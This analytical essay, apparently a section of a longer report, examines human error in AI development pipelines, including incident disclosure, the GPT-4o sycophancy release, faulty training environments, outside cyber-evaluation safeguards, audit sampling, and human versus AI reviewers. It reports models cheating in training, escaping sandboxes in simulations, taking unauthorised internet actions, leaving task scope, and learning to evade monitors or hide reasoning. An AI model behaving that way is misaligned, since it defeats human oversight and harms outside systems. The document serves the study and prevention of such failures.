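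Public outage reports contain even less about causes. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers 537 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. Only 33 (6%) came with a postmortem, the company's later explanation of the incident. OpenAI published 29 of these and the other companies two each.

Incidents at all three companies peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they were more common on weekdays. Staff making changes during working hours could produce this pattern, but so could heavier use at those times. Chu and colleagues suggest that heavier weekday use explains the weekday pattern, because it did not appear at Character.AI, which people use mostly for leisure. The comparison is weak because it includes only 36 reports from Character.AI.

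### What incident databases record

Newer studies classify AI incidents in more detail, but mostly by what the software did. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, and groups them by the boundary between components where each failure began. The sample includes only incidents that users noticed or that alerted an engineer on call, so it would miss silent errors like the exposed chains of thought.

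*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) codes each incident by the stage of the interaction and by the role that people around the AI agent actually held when it failed. This coding could show whether someone was approving each action or had left the agent to work alone. But the categories describe interaction with a finished agent, not the work of the staff who trained, tested and released it.

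*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a case study of ordinary software development at one company, traced defects to the phase where they arose and to the human error behind them, using categories based on Rasmussen's and Reason's. When a defect had two origins, such as a faulty database design and a separate coding fault, the study counted it under both. An AI company could classify its own incidents the same way, without having to pick one cause for each as the Microsoft researchers did.

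The public databases are much further from this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the main ones, which mostly record the type of harm, its severity, the sector and the kind of risk. A scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closest to recording human error. It covers whether a person or an AI system caused the problem, whether they intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment, but it would not distinguish a wrong setting from a bad release decision.

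The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, offers several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. One difficulty is that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes, as Pittaras and McGregor (2022) acknowledge in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Their scheme therefore relies on experts to infer the likely technical causes, and it would be even harder to infer that an engineer forgot a step.

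### Why companies might mostly report slips

The apparent clustering could come from what companies choose to disclose. A wrong setting has a clear cause and a quick fix, and a company can admit to one without embarrassing senior management, but a bad decision implicates the people who approve the company's public statements. Many bad decisions also never cause a recognizable incident. If a company releases a model that gives slightly worse advice than the old one, nothing may visibly break.

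Reporting laws would not fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers some deceptive behaviour by models before it causes harm. Accidentally exposing a chain of thought to reward code would apparently meet neither definition. AI also lacks the kind of widely used system for reporting near misses that aviation has.

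Companies' reports to investors are also vague. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies in many industries. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or lacked detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. A count of mentions also doesn't measure how many incidents companies leave out, which would require comparing the filings with known incidents.

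Even widely known failures can lack a public explanation. *Incidents in the news*, a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine outages at large organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026. The blogger could find no details of what had failed in three of them, including one at Anthropic.

However, companies sometimes admit to bad judgement, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o. Anthropic has acknowledged that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, in its company-wide security drive in spring 2026. It has also described a near miss in February 2026, when it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating, including notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one.

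Disclosures may also leave out many slips. People correct most of their slips before anyone else notices, and a silent error in training may never be found. It is unclear whether slips or errors of judgement are more under-reported.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o is the clearest disclosed case of people correctly carrying out a wrong plan. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, describes how the updated model tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

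The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI reviewed the new version in several ways before release. Automatic tests measured its abilities and behaviour on fixed sets of questions. Safety tests could block the release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether it behaved sensibly, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

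The automatic test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI then decided to release the update despite the testers' subjective doubts, citing positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly thought the biggest failure was letting the automatic tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks.

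The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. It has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics are good.

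The people making the decision heard the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Nobody is known to have chosen the wrong file, forgotten a required test or lost a message, so a better settings menu or handoff note would not have helped.

Commercial goals may explain why OpenAI favoured the evidence it did, since a company that competes for users has good reason to trust measures of what users like. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not say that commercial pressure affected the decision. Users' ratings also helped train the model and were among the measures in the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well in a test of approval, so the test was a poor independent check.

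This was only one release, so it is weak evidence against the view that routine errors are more common. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If this was one of them, the failure rate was one in five, close to HEART's 0.16 for complex judgements. But with one failure in five updates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The case is better evidence about harm, because one decision affected a very large number of people, so it bears more on the fourth premise, about where to spend effort, than on the third.

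### Objections to counting human errors

Some safety researchers would reject the table's column for kinds of error. Sidney Dekker holds that "human error" is a label people attach to an action once they know it ended badly, and that investigators should ask why the action made sense at the time. Erik Hollnagel argues that people make the same adjustments and take the same shortcuts whether work goes well or badly. Nancy Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control of a whole system, including its managers and regulators, rather than to a chain of errors with one root cause.

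Surfing Complexity takes a similar approach to a failure at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Its engineers wrote a script to move secret keys between security devices, and a bug in the script cut a key to a single byte. A count of errors by step would record this as a coding error.

Several constraints, some of them meant to improve security, pushed the engineers towards a risky workaround. Customers wanted the keys held in Europe and the United States, but the devices for the American site were late, and company policy allowed such devices only at certified sites. The engineers therefore created the keys in India and planned to move them. The new devices came from a different manufacturer, so the engineers had to write their own script. They also seem to have believed that Google's rules gave them until 15 June 2025 to register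 the new certificates.

The open connection in Irregular's tests could also be classified in several ways: as one wrong setting at Irregular, as a check that neither company made, or as a result of the short deadlines. Anthropic also identifies a design problem, because it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also left outside evaluations out of its security drive, which was a decision about priorities. The incident's category in a table depends on which of these an investigator treats as the cause.

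Causes can also arise earlier than anything the disclosed accounts describe. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from human ratings biased by the raters' instructions. An investigator who looked only at the model's last action would never find those instructions.

People who count errors by step can accept most of this. Reason's theory includes latent conditions, and a step where many people go wrong is probably badly designed. Counting errors then helps a company decide which step's design to examine, without blaming anyone. Deadlines and awkward rules are present in almost all work, including work that goes well, so to show that they caused a failure, an investigator needs comparable cases where the pressure was lower.

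Even the eMudhra case may include an ordinary error. The blogger points out that Google's policy seems to have given companies in eMudhra's position until June 2026. If so, somebody misread the rule, and rechecking the date might have removed much of the time pressure.

### The models' own behaviour

Anthropic does not believe that operational problems alone explain the incidents in Irregular's tests, and a similar case shows that this kind of failure can happen without a set-up error. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

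But part of Anthropic's explanation involves human work. The company has found that faulty training environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour, particularly those in which a model can cheat or can succeed only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

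This experiment used only environments known to be open to cheating, so it does not show how much harm a few such environments do among many sound ones. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour. People or their AI tools build the environments, but it is difficult to write a scoring rule that a capable model can't exploit, so failures at it are probably more often mistakes than slips. They therefore do little to support the claim that errors cluster at simple, routine steps.

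### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An outside team could measure how much disclosure distorts the apparent clustering by taking a random sample of one company's failures, including errors that staff caught in time. The team could classify each failure by pipeline step, allow more than one cause, and use the company's logs to count the opportunities for error at each step. If the company prefers to report slips, they would make up a smaller share of the random sample than of its public disclosures.

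The role of judgement is harder to measure because releases are rare. A company could record its testers' doubts before each release, then compare the releases that went ahead despite serious doubts with the rest. If the doubted releases turned out no worse, the GPT-4o release would look more like an unlucky decision that seems obviously wrong only in hindsight. Collecting enough cases might take years unless several companies pooled their records.

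To study the models' behaviour, researchers could run several models through the same simulated tests, with and without the faulty setting. If the faulty setting leads to harm with only some models, the difference lies in the models. Anthropic has begun rerunning its own models with targeted changes to the environment.

Comparing total failures before and after a company fixes a step would help settle the dispute over organisational causes. If errors come mainly from particular steps, fixing one should reduce total failures by about the share that step caused. The total should fall by less if errors come mainly from pressures such as deadlines and rapid growth, because similar failures should then appear at other steps.

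Anthropic's rebuild of its training environments in spring 2026 added technical protections against exposing chains of thought, so it could serve as a test of whether protecting one part of a pipeline pushes errors into another. The rebuild can't have caused the similar-looking failure in the company's outside evaluations, an open connection that Anthropic discovered about two months after the freeze ended. That connection had been open since at least January, before the freeze began.

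## Ways to reduce errors at these steps

An engineer may open a network exception to fix a bug and forget to close it. To prevent this, a company could send reminders, add the step to a checklist or ask a colleague to check the settings. It could also make every exception expire after a day, so nobody has to remember to close it.

Safety specialists usually rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. For an AI pipeline, the order would look roughly like this, starting with the remedies they would expect to work best:

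1. Remove the step. Network exceptions expire on their own.
2. Make the safe setting the default. Uploaded files stay private until someone publishes them.
3. Add a forcing function, which prevents work from continuing until someone has done a required step. A hacking test will not start until an engineer has confirmed that its machines cannot reach an outside website.
4. Check automatically. A program scans each software package for source code and warns the engineer.
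5. Use a checklist. The release manager goes through ten items before publishing.
6. Add a reviewer. A colleague reads the configuration file.
7. Train or remind people.

The categories overlap. An automatic check that can block a release, which engineers often call a gate, is also a forcing function.

A safe default mainly makes forgetting less harmful and much easier to notice, though people may forget just as often. If files are public by default, an engineer who forgets to change the setting exposes a draft, and nothing looks wrong. The same lapse with a private default leaves an announcement hidden, and a colleague soon asks where it is.

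Published rankings differ in detail. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* lists forcing functions and removing unnecessary steps among its stronger actions, checklists among its intermediate ones and double checks among its weaker ones. ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies*, a list for medication safety, puts forcing functions first, automation second and simplification third. It groups checklists with double checks and gives punishment no value.

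These rankings rest partly on judgement. *Learning from high-risk industries may not be straightforward* explains that they order remedies by presumed effectiveness. ECRI's *Implement high-leverage and layered risk-reduction strategies using ISMP's hierarchy of effectiveness* notes that stronger remedies are also harder to introduce and recommends combining several kinds of remedy.

The order works better for slips and lapses than for mistakes such as the GPT-4o release. A forcing function might have made OpenAI's managers answer the testers' doubts in writing, but they could still have answered badly. Training should also rank higher when the problem is ignorance, as with an engineer who has never heard that reasoning should stay out of reward code.

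### Barcode checks on medicines

Nurses usually have no colleague at the bedside to catch their errors, so many hospitals have them scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. A computer warns them if the scans don't match the doctor's order.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, compared units of a teaching hospital before and after it introduced a bar-code system. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 orders that staff had copied onto medication records.

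| | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicines, excluding timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful events, excluding timing errors | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% |

Unlike most of the hospital figures above, these are true error rates, because the researchers counted the opportunities for error. Errors in giving medicines fell by 41%. Copying errors disappeared, presumably because the new system transferred orders electronically. If so, removing a step reduced errors more than checking one did. This fits the ranking, although copying an order is simpler than giving a medicine.

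The hospital did not assign units at random, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The observers could presumably see whether a nurse was using a scanner. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed a patient, but the study did not measure actual injuries.

Results elsewhere vary widely. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites reductions of 65% to 86%. In a Dutch study of six wards, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, the share of doses with an error fell only from 19.5% to 15.8%. The hospital introduced automated packing of single doses at the same time, and the study had no control group, so the barcodes may not have caused even this smaller improvement.

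Staff also work around the scanners. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) classified these workarounds and their causes. The study covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 doses, according to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they gave, and the researchers found 31 causes of workarounds, including missing barcodes.

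Some of those overrides were surely justified, because a nurse holding the correct medicine with a damaged label has little choice. But overriding can become a habit, as with the drug alerts described earlier. If an AI company's connection check breaks on the night of an urgent test, an engineer will look for the command that skips it, and may use that command again when the check is working.

### Surgical checklists

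The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania, that introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist intended to improve communication and make care more consistent.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, but hospitals around the world went on to adopt the checklist.

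A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations in the three months before and three months after each of 101 hospitals introduced one. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

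A small sample can't explain why the Ontario result differs from the first study's. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, whereas deaths in the first study's eight hospitals fell by almost half. The checklist may have had a modest benefit in Ontario, but an effect as large as the original one is very unlikely.

One explanation is that staff did not really use the checklists. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported using them in at least 98% of operations. Lucian Leape, who led the Boston medication study described earlier, doubted such figures (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where checklists were mandatory but staff fully completed them for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists. That comparison probably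 exaggerates the benefit, because staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

Another explanation is that something other than the checklist produced most of the earlier improvements. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies with large effects either added extensive team training or used much longer checklists that covered a patient's whole stay. (The I-PASS handoff programme also combined several measures.) Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them.

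An AI company that requires a release checklist could easily repeat Ontario's experience of near-perfect completion and little change in errors. Asking for evidence, such as the output of a network check, might help, because an engineer can tick "network checked" out of habit without running the check.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic combined several of these remedies in April 2026, when it froze changes to its training environments for a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, which should reduce the variation between them. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and repaired environments needed new certification before another training run. Anthropic has not said whether software enforces this requirement, which would make it a forcing function.

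Anthropic flagged more than 10% of environments during the freeze but has not published a comparable figure for the period since, so the published data don't show how much the changes helped. To measure this, it could have one team check random samples of environments from before and after the rebuild, using the same criteria. Each sample would need about 430 environments to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flagged share from 10% to 5%.

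After the July 2026 incidents in Irregular's tests, Anthropic also asked outside organisations to commit to a set of practices if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
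- The tester confirms that the model can actually complete the task.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

The first practice would add a check that nobody is known to have made on Irregular's machines. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify who should do this check, though the context suggests the tester.

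The rule about solvable tasks addresses what happens when a target is offline or a task is impossible. Anthropic says agents then often look for another way to finish, which can take them outside the exercise.

Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it reaches are part of a simulation.

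These practices are more reliable when software enforces them, for example by preventing a test from starting until the isolation check passes, than when they depend on people following a written rule. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations under the new practices but has not published how often testers follow them.

The company says it follows the same practices internally. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff ran monitors over recent internal evaluations and found that the company, like Irregular, had made errors in setting up tests. Models had used various incorrect sandbox settings, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

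OpenAI's main published remedy for exposed chains of thought is an automatic scan of training runs. Redwood Research thinks the scan may reliably prevent this error in future, but cautions against focusing too much on the error, because models may also learn to hide their reasoning in other ways, such as from training on the outputs of earlier models.

Neither company has published error rates from before and after any of these changes. The freeze and the scan have found real faults, but nobody outside the companies knows how many they missed. OpenAI could estimate its scan's miss rate by planting known exposures in test runs and counting how many the scan misses.

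### How many samples an audit needs

A company without an automatic scan could look for exposed reasoning by checking a random sample of training episodes. If a share f of episodes has the fault and the auditor checks n of them, the chance that at least one faulty episode is in the sample is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic's two disclosed errors affected about 8% and fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of detection is very different at those two rates:

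| Share of episodes affected | Share of faulty episodes the auditor recognises | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | All | 36 |
| 8% | Half | 74 |
| 0.01% | All | About 30,000 |
| 0.01% | Half | About 60,000 |

At five minutes each, reviewing 36 episodes would take three hours and reviewing 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A small manual audit could have found the larger error but would almost certainly have missed the smaller one.

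The calculation assumes that the auditor draws episodes at random from the whole training run and sees exactly what the reward code received. An ordinary transcript shows the model's reasoning whether or not the reward code could read it, so reading transcripts alone would not reveal the error.

Recognising faults matters as much as sample size. An auditor who recognises half of the faulty episodes needs about twice as many samples, but one who doesn't know that the reasoning should be absent will never find the fault. Even if 36 samples contain no faults, the auditor can be fairly confident only that the fault affects less than about 8% of episodes.

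Sampling only the requests where an error is likely can save a lot of work. Anthropic's smaller error, for example, occurred only in requests for long reports related to misuse. Suppose such requests made up 1% of all episodes, and 1% of them had the error. An auditor who sampled only those requests would need 299 samples instead of 30,000, but would have to suspect that kind of request beforehand.

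Reviewers can check one episode from every environment instead of guessing which environments are faulty. If a company has 1,000 environments and 80 of them expose the reasoning every time, this check would find all 80. A random sample of 36 episodes would contain about three faulty ones, enough to show that there is a problem but not to find every environment that needs repair.

A program could do some of this checking by changing only the reasoning in a completed episode, scoring the episode again and comparing the two rewards. Graders sometimes give different scores to identical text, so the program would have to repeat the comparison many times to detect a small effect.

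### A second reviewer or an automatic gate

The hypothetical company in the earlier example makes 30 procedural errors a year in 10,000 changes. Suppose a reviewer checks every change and misses 10% of the errors, which leaves three a year. The company could then add a second reviewer, who would also miss 10% when working alone, or an automatic gate before the first reviewer.

The gate can detect only one class of error, such as incorrect network settings. Suppose 18 of the 30 errors (60%) belong to this class and the gate stops 95% of them. The reviewer then receives the 0.9 errors that the gate missed and the 12 from other classes, for a total of 12.9. The reviewer misses 10% of these, which leaves 1.29 errors.

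| What the company adds | Errors left if each reviewer misses 10% | Errors left if each reviewer misses 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 18.3 |
| Second reviewer, moderate dependence | 0.69 | 12.2 |
| Second reviewer, high dependence | 1.65 | 14.7 |
| Automatic gate | 1.29 | 7.9 |

With good reviewers, whether a second reviewer or the gate leaves fewer errors depends on how strongly the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Under moderate dependence, the second reviewer leaves about half as many errors as the gate. Under high dependence, which is closer to what the studies of nurses and of Claude Code's users suggest, the gate leaves fewer.

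The last column uses the miss rate from the experiment in which people checked an agent's code for silent defects. At that miss rate, the gate is clearly the best option. It beats a moderately dependent second reviewer whenever the miss rate is above about 34%.

The comparison also depends on what share of the errors the gate covers. To match a moderately dependent second reviewer who misses 10%, the gate would have to cover a class that makes up about 81% of the errors. A company that has never sorted its errors by type can't know whether a gate would cover 20% or 80% of them.

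The comparison also assumes that the first reviewer's miss rate stays the same after the company adds the gate. It could rise because the errors that get past the gate may be harder to catch, or because the reviewer may relax knowing that software has already checked the change. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 13%, the gate loses its advantage over even a highly dependent second reviewer.

All these figures count errors, not harm. A second reviewer who catches an occasional disastrous error could be worth more than a gate that catches mostly trivial ones.

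### The costs of checks

Manual checks take time on every change. A second reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 10,000 changes would need 833 hours a year. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of sound changes and each false alert takes ten minutes to resolve, the gate would take about 17 hours a year, plus the time to build and maintain it.

Automatic checks can save time. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, hospital pharmacists said scanning could replace a colleague's manual double check.

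The gate in this example would block about 100 sound changes and 17 faulty ones, so roughly six out of seven alerts would be false. This could tempt staff to override the gate, which may matter more than the time spent on false alerts.

Larger interventions also delay other work. Besides the April freeze, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. During its wider security drive in the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. These measures had several purposes, so only part of the delay can be attributed to preventing set-up errors. A smaller company might find such a pause much harder to manage.

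People can also make errors when setting up checks. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units*, a review of reviews, describes five studies of software for ordering medicines. Errors fell in three studies but rose in the other two, and the increase was probably due to predefined options in the software. A default saves people from choosing a setting each time, but if it is wrong, everyone who accepts it makes the same error.

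A broken gate can be especially hard to notice because it looks the same as a gate with nothing to block. If someone accidentally switched off the gate in the example for three months, the year's total would rise from 1.29 to about 1.7 errors, slightly more than with a highly dependent second reviewer. The company could catch this by regularly sending a harmless planted error through the gate and checking whether the gate blocks it.

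If training penalises behaviour that a monitor catches, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified its escape classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this.

### Replacing human reviewers with AI

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, and companies already use them widely. Anthropic, for example, automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they merge. AI reviewers also don't get tired, and a company can measure how often they miss errors by testing them on thousands of planted ones, which would be slow and expensive with people.

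Some of the evidence described earlier also favours AI. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the company's human testers did, and people sometimes dismissed the company's automatic warnings when the warnings were right. At the software company that doubled its output, the revert rate stayed flat as automated review spread, although that rate doesn't count silent faults.

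The main argument against replacing human reviewers with AI is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Suppose one error in five comes from a misunderstanding that both AIs share, and the reviewer misses all of these errors and 10% of the rest. It then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of all errors. A person who doesn't share the misunderstanding and misses 25% of errors would do better.

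Redwood Research expects AI systems that take over development work to try hard at whatever training might check, and to overlook problems such as accidentally exposed reasoning. It also says a model could deliberately undermine safety work. A reviewer built on the same model might be an unreliable check on either problem.

Using one AI reviewer everywhere also concentrates the risk. Replacing human reviewers adds another routine set-up step, because somebody has to write and update the AI reviewer's instructions. A careless edit to those instructions could affect the review of every change in the company, whereas a person having a bad afternoon may wrongly approve a few.

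Human reviewers share blind spots too, as the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified suggest, so giving the reviewer different information may matter more than having a human do the review. A company could give its AI reviewer the original requirement without the author's explanation, or use a model from another developer. Another developer's model would help less if it had been trained on similar material.

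The evidence favours AI review for frequent approvals with a clear right answer, such as whether a command is dangerous. There is much less evidence about decisions such as whether a model is safe to release, where nobody has a large set of cases with known answers. Those decisions are also rare enough for people to spend days on each one.

A company can combine human and AI review. It could test both kinds of reviewer on the same planted errors and see which ones only the people catch. If people add as little as they did in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the company could stop asking them to approve every command and instead have them investigate a random sample of the AI reviewer's approvals.
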